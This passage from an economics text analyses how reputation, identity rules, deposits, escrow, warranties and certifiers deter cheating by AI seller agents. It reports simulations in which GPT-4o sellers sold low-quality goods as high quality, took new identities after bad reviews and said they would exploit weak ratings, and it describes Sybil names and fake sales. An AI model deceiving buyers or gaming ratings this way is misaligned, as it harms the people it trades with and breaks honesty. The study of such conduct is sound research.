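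Kandori showed that fear of a general collapse can keep a group honest, and that fear would also let players trust newcomers. But in a large population someone cheats by mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse at once. The convention that survives requires newcomers to cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. A player with a good record then has no reason to cheat and return under a new identity, because it would be treated as a newcomer again.

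The proof that nothing does much better first shows that established players must expect to earn more than newcomers, by a large enough margin that players don't gain by cheating and returning under a new name. It then shows that the least wasteful way to create that margin is to transfer value from newcomers to established players instead of destroying it. The dues use up about 5% of the gains from full cooperation if players stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% if they stay for only four, so easily replaced names do more harm in markets where traders come and go quickly.

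Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers are treated less favourably in real markets. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately.

By their reasoning, idle rounds are a poor form of dues because they destroy trade. A newcomer in the summary market could instead sell its first careful summary for 2.67, which is less than it costs to produce. This deters resets just as well, but it costs the newcomer 3.33 instead of 3.8, and the money goes to a buyer.

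Idle rounds are even less attractive when sellers are software, because a seller can register a hundred names today and let the rest age while it trades under the first. When it needs a new name, it can switch without missing any trades, so cheating is worth 50 again. A seller can also place the cheap first orders itself, just as it can fake sales to earn ratings. A non-refundable fee of 3.33 per name, paid to a third party, avoids both problems.

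But one fee rarely suits everybody. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, so a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. Sellers of summaries differ in how much they can gain by cheating. One that can fill 1,000 orders before the first complaint makes an extra 3,000 by cheating, so the fee has to be about 3,000 to deter it. A small honest firm that expects to sell 200 summaries at a profit of 2 each would earn only 400 before the fee, so it will never join.

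Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one free pseudonym per market, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer checks each applicant's identity and whether they already have a pseudonym, but never learns which pseudonym it has approved. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which transfers the signature to a letter the signer can't read. Players can still use ordinary names, but nobody trusts players who do. Ford and Strauss likewise blame most bad behaviour online on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They suggest handing out pseudonyms at in-person events so that each person gets only one.

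### How a better reputation can tempt a seller

In the calculation above, a seller either has a good reputation or doesn't. Gatta and colleagues let reputation build gradually and find that a seller can become more dangerous as its reputation improves.

In the model, a seller has a reputation level F, which is its average score, and a maturity M, which measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business v the seller attracts. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so a seller with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

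In each round the seller chooses between honesty and cheating. An honest seller earns a fee f on each unit of business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later scores. A seller that cheats takes a larger share θ of the business it is handling, but only once, then pays a reset cost and starts again with F and M both at 0.01.

The main result is easiest to see when reputation changes very slowly, so that v stays roughly constant. Honesty is then worth fv/(1 − d), and cheating is worth θv plus a constant for the fresh start. An extra unit of business therefore adds f/(1 − d) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of cheating. If θ is larger than f/(1 − d), a better reputation makes cheating more attractive relative to honesty.

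Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 0.06, a θ of 0.7 and a reset cost of 0.05. At d = 0.95, an extra unit of business adds 1.2 to the value of honesty and 0.7 to the value of cheating, so reputation has its usual effect: sellers with more business have more reason to stay honest. At d = 0.9, an extra unit adds only 0.6 to the value of honesty, less than it adds to the value of cheating. A seller with less than about 45% of the maximum business then stays honest because the reset cost outweighs the gain from cheating, while a larger seller does better by cheating.

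Even this may be too optimistic about small sellers. The model assumes that every seller that cheats pays the reset cost and returns to the market. A seller that could leave for good would avoid that cost, so rules about new names could not deter it, and with these numbers it would gain by cheating whatever its size.

The outlook is better for contract summaries. A careful seller keeps 2 out of a price of 6 and a careless one keeps 5, so f is one third and θ is five sixths. Growth strengthens honesty whenever d is above 0.6, the same threshold as in the simple calculation for a single seller. Sellers that handle large sums for a small fee are more worrying, such as a purchasing agent that holds its customers' money.

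If a seller that cheats can keep trading under its old name, its score drops only a little and its long history survives. Forcing it to start again from almost nothing generally leaves fewer situations in which cheating is profitable. In an open market, though, the seller can choose either option and will pick whichever leaves it better off. Buyers should therefore treat a proven fraud as the end of a record rather than average it in with years of good scores.

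Among sellers that are always honest, those with higher scores spend less on quality, because a further improvement brings in less extra business. Honest sellers with more mature records spend more, because a better score is worth more when plenty of evidence supports it.

Gatta and colleagues derive all this from assumptions and use no market data. In the model, ratings are accurate and immediate, nobody runs Sybils, and buyers respond to F and M by a fixed formula without considering whether a large seller is about to cheat. Buyers who understood the model would limit how much business they entrusted to any one seller at a time. The simple rule about f and θ also holds reliably only when reputation changes slowly. If each round counts for 10% or 20% of the score, the temptation to cheat can rise with reputation in some situations and fall in others.

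### Tying agents to legal persons

The surest way to stop an agent from starting over is to make it impossible to get a second identity. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a set of proposals on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want every agent to have an ID that leads to a legal entity with human oversight. They argue that it should become customary for agents to refuse to trade with any agent that lacks such an ID, or whose legal entity has only other AI agents behind it. Without an ID, someone harmed by an agent may not know where it runs, who deployed it or how it has behaved before.

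Chan and colleagues also want such links to be possible, but not compulsory everywhere. They stress that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or it could confirm only that a real person is responsible. Privacy risks remain. Files leak, whistleblowers may keep quiet, and attackers can use records of an agent's activity to pick valuable targets.

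Open registration, as on ERC-8004, avoids most of these problems. Nobody needs identity documents that a foreign platform will accept, which helps small sellers and cross-border trade, and there is no central file of names to steal. But it makes fraud with many accounts easy. Chan and colleagues mention someone who automated both making music and streaming it through fake accounts, and collected more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify.

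The two camps are partly arguing about different things. A link to a legal person can stop a principal from keeping several records, and it can give a cheated buyer someone to sue. A buyer in Lisbon won't sue a seller in Manila over a summary that cost 6, so only the limit on records matters for small purchases. Once-in-a-lifetime pseudonyms would impose that limit without identifying anyone to the other traders. A buyer who commissions work for 60,000 has good reason to insist on a name and address.

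Neither method can prevent fraud completely. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their identity, but a seller that expects to make thousands by cheating can pay someone well to lend theirs. Companies are legal persons too, and an owner can form a new one when the old one's record goes bad, so the ID has to identify the people behind the company. Hadfield and Koh discuss making agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize, which raises the same problem. Unless each agent had to hold substantial assets, an owner could create a new one for every fraud.

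Hadfield and Koh also ask whether an agent that breaks a contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted forever. The ban need not be permanent if names are. In the summary example, a two-round ban is enough to deter cheating.

### Selling a good name

The owner of a permanent name can still sell it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied firms whose only asset is their name, in a market where customers don't notice when a firm changes owners. Names with good records sell in this market, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy them. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, adds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but the market for names still doesn't separate better sellers from worse ones.

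Bad sellers buy good names because they can't earn them. In the example with two idle rounds, a careful seller's business is worth 16.2 if it is new and 20 if it is established, so a careful newcomer would pay up to 3.8 for a clean record. If buyers also require newcomers to pass a trial that weak software fails, the owner of weak software can enter the market only by buying a name. The owner would pay up to 5 for a name, even if it could be used for only one careless order, and much more when complaints are slow to arrive.

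In *Observable Reputation Trading*, Hakenes and Peitz (2006) reach the opposite conclusion for businesses whose customers can see the change of owner. Their example is the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients with private insurance bring in higher fees and are more likely to leave. A good doctor who buys a practice with many such patients will keep them, while a bad doctor will lose them after treating them and so bids less. Good new doctors therefore buy from good previous owners, and patients are right to stay.

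This depends on patients recognising a bad doctor after one treatment. Buyers of contract summaries may not recognise a bad seller for months, so the market for those sellers' names probably looks more like the one Tadelis describes, even if every sale of a name is public. Owners can also easily keep a sale secret. The blockchain records the transfer of an ERC-8004 identifier, but an owner can instead give the buyer the key or sell the company that holds it.

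One argument for letting sellers sell their names is that a clean name fetches a better price, which gives a seller a reason to take care over its last orders. Hakenes and Peitz cite models in which this works. Filipovich (2000) tested the idea in several theoretical economies where buyers have imperfect information, and found that trade in names did not improve the quality of what people sold and could make it worse.

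## Deposits, escrow and warranties

A seller that plans to leave after its next order has no future business to lose, but it can still lose a deposit it had to post before starting work.

### Who holds the money and when it moves

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the work passes or fails. With a deposit, a third party holds the seller's money, which the seller forfeits if a verifier finds that it broke its promise. A warranty is a promise to pay the buyer if the work falls short of a stated claim.

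| | Whose money | Who holds it | When it moves | What triggers this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Buyer's | Third party | After every job, to the seller or back to the buyer | Acceptance, rejection or a deadline |
| Deposit | Seller's | Third party | Back to the seller at the end of an agreed period, or away from it sooner | A finding that the seller broke its promise |
| Warranty | Seller's | Seller | Only if something goes wrong | A successful claim by the buyer |

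A single job can combine deposits, escrow and warranties. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard for agent jobs that holds the fee in escrow, separate from the seller's deposit. An evaluator releases or refunds the fee, while the deposit backs an insurer's promise to compensate the buyer. A warranty without a deposit is worth only what the buyer can collect, which may be nothing if the seller has vanished.

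x402 payments have none of this protection built in, and buyer agents can be careless with money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents with simulated sellers. When agents were billed a second time for data they had already bought, they paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Escrow would leave time to reverse such payments, but someone would have to notice the mistake before the funds were released.

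### How large the deposit has to be

A seller of contract summaries gains 3 by doing a job carelessly. Let r be the chance that it loses its deposit for a careless job, which requires the buyer to notice, complain and get a correct verdict. Taking care is at least as profitable if r times the deposit is at least 3, so the deposit must be at least 3/r.

| Chance of being caught and correctly judged | Minimum deposit | Minimum deposit if the price of 6 is also in escrow |
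|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 15 | 9 |
| 5% | 60 | 54 |

Escrow has the same effect as a deposit of 6, because a seller that loses the dispute doesn't get paid. If buyers catch half of all careless summaries, escrow is enough by itself.

These figures are for hidden effort, where the seller could do the job properly and earn 2. A seller with weak software can't do the job properly, so it will stay in the market as long as it expects any profit. To keep it out, the deposit has to cost it 5 per order on average. When r is 20%, that takes a deposit of 25 instead of 15.

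The seller also needs a separate deposit for each order in progress. If it has 1,000 open orders and a single deposit of 15, it risks 15 to gain 3,000.

### When a warranty separates good sellers from bad

A warranty can work as a signal in Spence's sense if offering it is profitable only for sellers of good work. Suppose buyers pay 6 for a summary with a warranty and refuse to buy one without. The warranty pays W after a successful claim. The probability of a successful claim is r for a careless summary and w for a careful one, where the claim succeeds by mistake. A careful seller offers the warranty if the expected payout, wW, is less than 2, and a seller with weak software stays out of the market if its expected payout, rW, is more than 5. W therefore has to lie between 5/r and 2/w.

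If careless work leads to a successful claim 20% of the time (r) and careful work does so 5% of the time (w), any payout between 25 and 40 separates careful sellers from careless ones. If w rises to 8%, both limits are 25 and the range disappears. In general, a warranty can separate sellers in this market only if careful work leads to successful claims less than 40% as often as careless work.

In Spence's signaling model, even productive workers had to pay for education to signal their ability. A careful seller that signals quality with a deposit gets the money back, so if verdicts are accurate, it loses only the use of the money while it is held. A warranty also covers the work the buyer received, so the seller gains nothing by passing a test with a strong model and then switching to a weak one.

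### Warranties in a market of AI agents

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warranties in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller had a production budget of 18 per round and chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. The platform fixed the price at 8 for goods advertised as high quality and 3 for the rest. Buyers learned the true quality after paying.

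| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as such | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, sold as such | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 6 | −4 |
| The same, with a warranty and a successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach a warranty to any product, backed by a deposit of 8 if they advertised it as high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1, and the software always resolved challenges correctly. The table shows the averages over five runs of each version.

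| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total seller profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from 13% of the total to 3%, and both sides earned more, mainly because sellers made more high-quality goods.

Under warranty, a deceptive sale earns less than an honest one if buyers challenge more than a quarter of deceptive sales. If they challenge a share p, a deceptive sale earns 6 − 8p on average, compared with 4 for an honest sale of a high-quality good. The paper's appendix gives the same threshold. But low-quality goods are cheaper to make, so a dishonest seller can offer more of them. With 18 to spend, it can make nine and expect to earn 54 − 72p by selling them all as high quality. The best honest plan is to make four high-quality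 goods and one low-quality one, for a profit of 17. To make the dishonest plan less profitable than this, buyers have to challenge slightly more than half of deceptive sales, assuming deposits don't use up part of the 18, which the paper leaves unclear. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since a successful challenge costs 1 and wins 8.

The published totals suggest that no buyer challenged a sale. If every sale in the warranty markets had gone unchallenged, sellers would have made 1,625.4, which is exactly the reported figure. The buyers' total also matches what they would have made if they had paid no challenge fees and won no deposits. Either there were no challenges or the totals leave them out. If there were none, the sellers were responding to the description of the penalty in their instructions, and the experiment did not test whether AI buyers enforce warranties.

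The experiment was also a weak test of ratings. Buyers could afford everything on sale and bought all of it in every run, so a bad rating never lost a seller an order. Lei and colleagues note that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale under these conditions. It would have done the same in the warranty markets, by leaving the warranty off its deceptive goods. GPT-4o cheated much less than this in both the ratings and the warranty markets.

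### Stated intentions and a price war

In the ratings-only markets, the researchers also asked every seller in every round how it would act in five situations where ratings are weak. Each question offered one exploitative answer and one honest or patient one.

| Exploitative answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sell low quality in the final round, before the record disappears | 100% |
| Take a new identity after many bad reviews | 63.4% |
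| Sell low quality at the start, when buyers have no record to consult | 43.4% |
| Cut prices to build a reputation quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23.2% |
| Act dishonestly while ratings are delayed | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues treat these answers as evidence that the agents plan to exploit ratings, which seems too strong. The sellers had instructions to maximise profit, and the question about a new identity described every seller as having a history of fraud, whether or not it had one. Sellers said they would take a new identity 63% of the time, but they did so in about 11% of decisions.

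In another set of runs, sellers could message each other, and the researchers posted news of financial trouble in the sellers' channel. After news of higher platform fees, there were 7.4 deceptive sales per run with ratings alone and none with warranties. After news of an urgent loan payment, there were 9.6 with ratings alone and 1.0 with warranties. After news of a price war, warranties made little difference. There were 9.8 deceptive sales per run without them and 8.0 with them.

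Lei and colleagues suggest that warranties become less effective when competition reduces honest sellers' profits. This is plausible in a real market, but the platform fixed prices in the simulation, so no seller's profit margin shrank and the sellers were reacting only to a text. With five runs per condition and standard deviations of about 7, a difference of 1.8 is also weak evidence either way.

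Deception with ratings alone varied widely between sets of runs. The main comparison had 45.8 deceptive sales per run, the runs in which sellers could exchange messages had under 10, and the runs with the interview questions had 131.6 deceptive listings. The set-up may therefore matter as much as the warranty. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model might use the option to leave the warranty off.

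### The earlier experiment with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had already tested warranties with 250 human buyers and reported, in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, that the warranties limited deception. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper from the same team, appears to describe the same experiment. Each person played up to seven rounds against seven automated sellers, in a market with or without optional warranties. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as language models, but the working paper lists fixed strategies, such as always cheating, or selling honestly for two rounds and then switching. An experiment with such sellers can't test whether warranties make anyone more honest, so it is better evidence about buyers.

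People valued the warranty, which raised a product's sales by almost twice as much as good ratings did. Products with a warranty made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier than products without one in the same market.

But buyers were worse off overall in the market with warranties. A product with a warranty cost 12 instead of 10, buyers had the same budgets as before, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also challenged claims that were true and lost the fee. In TruthMarketTwin, products cost the same with or without a warranty, which may partly explain why buyers there were better off with warranties.

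### The cost of tied-up capital

The cost of a deposit depends on how long the seller has to leave it. Suppose capital costs 10% a year and a company needs six months to discover a missing clause. A deposit of 15 then costs the seller 0.75 per order, out of a profit of 2. A deposit of 60 costs 3, so honest business becomes unprofitable. If the seller gets its money back after a day, either deposit costs almost nothing. But few buyers will have found mistakes by then, so r is much lower and the deposit has to be larger.

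Gatta and colleagues add deposits to their model of sellers that can cheat and start again. A seller that cheats forfeits its deposit once, but an honest seller pays for the tied-up capital in every round. If each unit of deposit costs *a* per round, its total discounted cost is *a*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. When that cost is less than 1, a larger deposit always makes cheating less attractive. In their example with a fee of 0.06 and *d* = 0.9, sellers became more tempted to cheat as they grew. If capital costs 2% per round, a deposit of more than one eighth of the business a seller handles makes them less tempted as they grow.

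When capital costs more than 1 − d, a larger deposit can increase a large seller's temptation to cheat, because it makes honest trade less profitable. In the model, this never makes an honest seller cheat as long as the capital cost per unit stays below the fee. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses. However, such assets may also be worth little to a buyer who receives them as compensation.

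Sellers could also save capital by using one deposit to back several promises, which blockchain services call restaking. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) describes the risk with the formula

σ²G²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

This is the variance of total losses. G is the total amount promised, σ² is the variance of the loss on each unit, ρ is the correlation between failures, and H measures how concentrated the promises are (1/n for n equal promises). With 100 equal promises that fail independently, the part in brackets is 0.01. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 0.21, and spreading the same total over more promises can't bring it below 0.2. A seller that runs every job on the same model could easily have correlated failures. Reusing a deposit increases G, and doubling G quadruples the variance.

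*SoK* (2025), a survey of services that guarantee in advance that a transaction will go onto a blockchain, warns that one forfeiture can lead to others when several services rely on the same deposited money. It describes a separate deposit for each service as safer.

### Small sellers

According to the same survey, compulsory deposits could leave the business to a few firms with plenty of capital. Voluntary warranties can also hurt sellers that can't afford them. In the experiment with human buyers, when warranties were available, products without one took about 1.5 rounds longer to make their first sale than products in the market where nobody could offer one.

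Deposits are still easier on small sellers than a flat entry fee of about 3,000. The total deposit grows with the number of open orders, so a firm with ten needs only 150 when r is 20%, and it gets the money back if it does the work properly. The firm could also pay an insurer to post the deposit. Because each deposit backs a particular order, a seller can't avoid losing it by changing its name.

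### False complaints and wrong verdicts

Escrow and deposits protect buyers from sellers, but they also let buyers gain from false complaints. If the buyer receives the seller's forfeited deposit, it has a reason to complain even when the work is good. Letting nobody receive the deposit avoids this, but it also gives the buyer less reason to report bad work.

In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) proposes making both sides bet on the outcome of a dispute. The buyer puts the price in escrow and must add a wager to dispute the delivery. The seller can then either give up, so that the buyer gets back the price and the wager, or match the wager and go to an arbiter. The winner receives the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

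If the arbiter is wrong with probability γ and the price is x, honesty is the best choice for both sides when the wager is between xγ/(1 − γ) and x(1 − γ)/γ. If the wager is smaller, a dishonest seller would fight the dispute in the hope of a wrong verdict, and if it is larger, an honest seller would not risk a wrong verdict by defending itself. For a summary priced at 6, the wager has to be between 1.5 and 24 if the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time, and between 4 and 9 if it is wrong 40% of the time. A wager equal to the price works for any error rate below 50%, but no wager works at 50%.

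This assumes that the buyer knows whether it got what it paid for, but the buyer of a contract summary often doesn't. With a wager of 6 and a perfect arbiter, the buyer wins 6 if the summary was careless and loses 6 if it was careful, so it will complain only if it thinks carelessness is more likely than not. The wager therefore discourages false complaints, but it also deters a buyer who reasonably puts the chance of carelessness at 40%.

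Wrong verdicts also make deposits more expensive for honest sellers. If a careful seller loses its deposit with probability w, the minimum deposit rises from 3/r to 3/(r − w). When r is 20% and w is 5%, the minimum deposit is 20, and the careful seller loses an average of 1 per order, half its profit. If w rises to 8%, which is 40% of r, the seller loses all of its profit, so the 40% limit on warranties applies to deposits too.

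Some designs take honest sellers' deposits even when the verdict is correct. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) studies a system that buys computations from several providers and can penalise all of them if an attack stops delivery. The paper notes that providers may refuse to post deposits they could lose after doing their own part. One remedy is to name a few providers who must deliver and take deposits only if all of them fail.

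Verdicts also cost money. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, gives the example of a freelance job with 2,000 USDC (a stablecoin worth about a dollar) in escrow, where filing a dispute costs 20 USDC, or 1% of the price. For a contract summary priced at 6 USDC, the same fee would be more than three times the price. If the fee is not refundable, a buyer certain of winning would complain only if it received a seller's deposit of more than 14 USDC on top of its refund. A deposit large enough to deter the seller from cheating may therefore be too small to make a complaint worthwhile.

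### Work that nobody can verify

If a verifier can't tell careful work from careless work, careful and careless sellers lose their deposits equally often, so no deposit is large enough to encourage care. Even very small deposits can work when software can check the goods. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a contract for digital goods in which both sides post deposits, and proves that honesty is the only equilibrium whatever the size of the deposits. The proof depends on a program that can recognise a false file. Such a program could confirm that the company received the file the seller had promised, but not that the summary in it was complete. The contract also locks the payment and both deposits forever if the buyer never responds.

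A seller can instead put a deposit behind a narrower promise that someone can check. For example, it can promise to make a certain number of passes over the contract and use a secure enclave to prove that it made them.

Secret trial jobs can also deter careless work. When one order in twenty was a trial, deterrence took a penalty of 80 per failed trial, which could come out of a deposit. A seller that does 1,000 orders carelessly will fail about 40 trials, so it needs a deposit of 3,200 if the results arrive only at the end.

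A platform could also deduct money from a seller's deposit based on the seller's overall complaint rate, using a rule like the one Yang and colleagues designed for ratings. The platform would not have to judge any single job, but buyers may discover problems too late. For example, the buyer of a contract summary may not notice that a clause is missing until long after the seller has its deposit back.

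## Marketplaces, certifiers and mediators

A platform can check identities, hold deposits and collect complaints for thousands of sellers at once, which no single buyer could do. It also decides which sellers to show to buyers, so buyers and sellers have to trust the platform as well as each other.

### What intermediaries do

A marketplace matches buyers with sellers and ranks the candidates. A certifier tests sellers or their work and reports the result. A mediator acts for parties who delegate a decision to it.

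Real businesses often combine these roles. An app store is a marketplace, but it also reviews apps before listing them, so it is partly a certifier. An auditor who signs a company's accounts, by contrast, is only a certifier, since she neither finds investors nor invests for them. An escrow agent is a mediator to which both sides have given control of the payment but nothing else.

Agentverse, a marketplace developed by Fetch.ai, hosts AI agents and runs a registry and a search service for them. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that the registry listed over 36,000 agents in March 2026. Anyone can register an agent, so a listing certifies very little.

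### Why an intermediary can know more and lose more

Suppose a good test of a seller's software costs 400. A company that gains at most 4 from a single contract summary will not pay for the test, but a marketplace that sends the seller 1,000 orders spends only 0.4 per order on it. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) shows that a middleman with expertise in testing quality can raise welfare in every equilibrium of a general bargaining model with adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection with Competitive Inspection* (Biglaiser and Friedman, 1999), efficient trade is impossible without middlemen, who inspect goods and sort buyers and sellers.

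An intermediary also has more to lose than a small seller. Suppose a marketplace earns a fee of 0.3 per order and handles 1,000 orders per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, its future fees are worth 2,700. A seller that switches to careless work gains 3 per order, so it can offer the marketplace at most 3 per order to ignore it. The marketplace does better by removing the seller unless it can collect that bribe on more than 900 orders before buyers notice and leave. Biglaiser and Friedman (1994), in *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality*, describe middlemen who discipline producers by dropping those whose quality slips. But buyers of credence services may take months to notice, and software agents could fill more than 900 orders in that time.

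*You Are Judged by the Company You Keep* (Choi and Peitz, 2016) shows that a supplier of unknown quality can overcome buyers' distrust by selling through a firm with an established reputation. This could replace some of the dues that a new seller would otherwise pay.

But a better-informed middleman does not always lead to better work. In Biglaiser and Li's *Middlemen* (2018), sellers make the least effort when the middleman can judge quality perfectly, or when there are many middlemen. A middleman who judges perfectly buys everything good, so buyers assume that any seller who approaches them directly was rejected. The seller then has nobody else to sell to, so the middleman can make an offer without considering what the seller invested in quality. Sellers expect this, so they invest nothing. A marketplace that commits to its fee before sellers invest would probably avoid the problem, because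 sellers could keep what they earn from better work.

### How little a certifier may reveal

A certifier that knows the quality of a good may not profit from telling buyers much about it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

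Suppose sellers offer a longer report that costs 6 to produce. Its value to a buyer depends on the seller's software and is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Buyers who can't tell the reports apart will pay at most the average value of 5, which is less than the production cost, so no reports are sold. A certifier then tests the software and passes every seller whose reports are worth at least 6. Certified sellers' reports are worth 8 on average, so buyers pay 8, and the certifier can charge sellers just under 2 per report. The certifier takes nearly all the gains from trade, and buyers still can't tell a report worth 6 from one worth 10.

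This certifier would earn half as much if it published exact scores. The best flat fee would still be 2, but sellers whose reports were worth between 6 and 8 could no longer afford it. If every report had been worth more than it cost, the certifier could have passed every seller and given buyers no new information. Sellers would still have paid, because buyers would have assumed that any report without a certificate was of the lowest quality.

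Competition can push a certifier to disclose more. Suppose a rival publishes exact scores for a fee of 1. A seller whose reports are worth 10 now keeps 3 per report instead of almost nothing, and every seller above 7 gains by switching. The sellers who stay with the old certifier offer reports worth 6.5 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of 6 plus the old certifier's fee of 2. The old certifier has to publish scores or cut its fee. Lizzeri proves that competition can lead to full disclosure, but this outcome isn't guaranteed. In the credit rating model of *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019), the leading certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets a minimal one.

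A pass mark also gives sellers little reason to do better than pass. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that when sellers can choose their quality, a certifier raises it, but not to the level it would reach if buyers could see quality for themselves. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim analyse the danger that sellers without a certificate lose their market altogether.

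Pass-or-fail labels are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratory, which tests product safety, typically keeps exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met an efficiency standard, whereas the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. A buyer agent can easily read a long table of test scores, so it gains little from the simplicity of a single badge.

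### A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two firms agree to swap contract summaries instead of paying for them. As before, a careful summary costs 4 to produce and is worth 10 to the firm that receives it, while a careless one costs 1 and is worth nothing. If both firms are careful, each gains 6. But each saves 3 by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and each loses 1.

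The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that can change this result without forcing anyone to take part. Each firm can do its own work or let a mediator do it. The mediator follows a published rule. If both firms delegate, it does careful work for both, but if only one delegates, it does careless work for that firm. The table lists firm A's gain first, then firm B's.

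| | B delegates | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 6, 6 | 9, −4 | −1, −1 |
| A is careful | −4, 9 | 6, 6 | −4, 9 |
| A is careless | −1, −1 | 9, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B delegates, A gets 6 by delegating, −1 by being careless and −4 by being careful. Delegating is never worse than being careless, whatever B does, so a firm loses nothing by delegating instead of being careless, even if it expects the other to stay out. Unlike with Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only with copies of themselves, neither firm needs to read the other's program. Both firms must trust the mediator to follow its rule, and the mediator must control the work itself, or their effort would again be hidden. This is feasible with software, since each firm could give the mediator a copy of its agent to run in a secure enclave.

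The mediator in this example knows what the work costs. Suppose instead that careful work costs some firms 12, and only the firm itself knows its cost. A high-cost firm won't delegate, because it would then lose 2 instead of 1. If the mediator excused any firm that reported a high cost, every firm would do so, since being excused raises its gain from 6 to 9.

A payment can solve this. If only one firm reports a high cost, it does careless work and pays the other firm 5. If both report a high cost, both do careless work and neither pays. A low-cost firm then loses 2 by lying, whatever its partner reports. An honest high-cost firm with a low-cost partner gains 4, and the partner gains 1.

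This works because there are only two possible costs and they are far apart. But under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, some worthwhile deals between a buyer and a seller will fail even with a mediator.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, propose a similar use of delegation to protect privacy. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question could count against her. If applicants commit their agents in advance to ask every permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, employers learn nothing about an applicant from her agent's questions. This protects her only if other applicants delegate too.

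### Whether agents will still need platforms

David Rothschild and other economists at Microsoft have argued that agents on both sides of a market could make today's platforms unnecessary. They also describe the possibility that a few large firms will run closed markets and become more powerful. Shahidi and colleagues, who study how agents reduce the cost of using markets, see forces pushing toward both outcomes. Which forces are stronger depends on several assumptions.

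Platforms exist because finding and talking to strangers takes time and effort. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent can collect many quotes in parallel and negotiate for as long as it has computing power. A buyer agent that can question every seller directly has less need for a platform's standard forms.

Platforms also screen sellers, refund buyers and settle disputes, so the premise that they do little more than connect buyers and sellers seems wrong. In the open registries of AI agents, most ratings come from reviewers of doubtful independence, which suggests that easy communication doesn't produce reliable information about strangers. This is probably the best argument that agents will still need intermediaries.

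The case against platforms also depends on people being able to use their own agents everywhere. Shahidi and colleagues compare bringing your own agent with using one that the platform provides. Your own agent can compare platforms and keep your preferences private, but the platform's agent has better access to the platform's data and may steer you towards whatever benefits the platform. Platforms are already using lawsuits, terms of service and technical rules to keep outside agents out, and if they succeed, users will have to use the platforms' agents.

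Competition can discipline platforms only if leaving one is easy. An agent can open an account on another platform in seconds, but a seller may not be able to take its good record there. Dey and Viradecha consider it an unsolved problem whether an agent from Agentverse could prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's cloud.

Agents will probably hurt platforms that only list sellers and help those that vet sellers or guarantee their work. This assumes that agents are good at comparing what they find.

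### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation. Assistant agents acted for customers, and service agents acted for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's assistant could search, send messages, receive offers and pay.

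A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it included everything requested, and nothing otherwise. Consumer welfare is the total worth of all purchases minus the total customers paid for them.

When the software gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. When assistants had to write their own searches and page through the results, welfare fell. The commercial models still did better than a buyer who knew every price but not which businesses offered the extras, so their conversations with service agents produced useful information.

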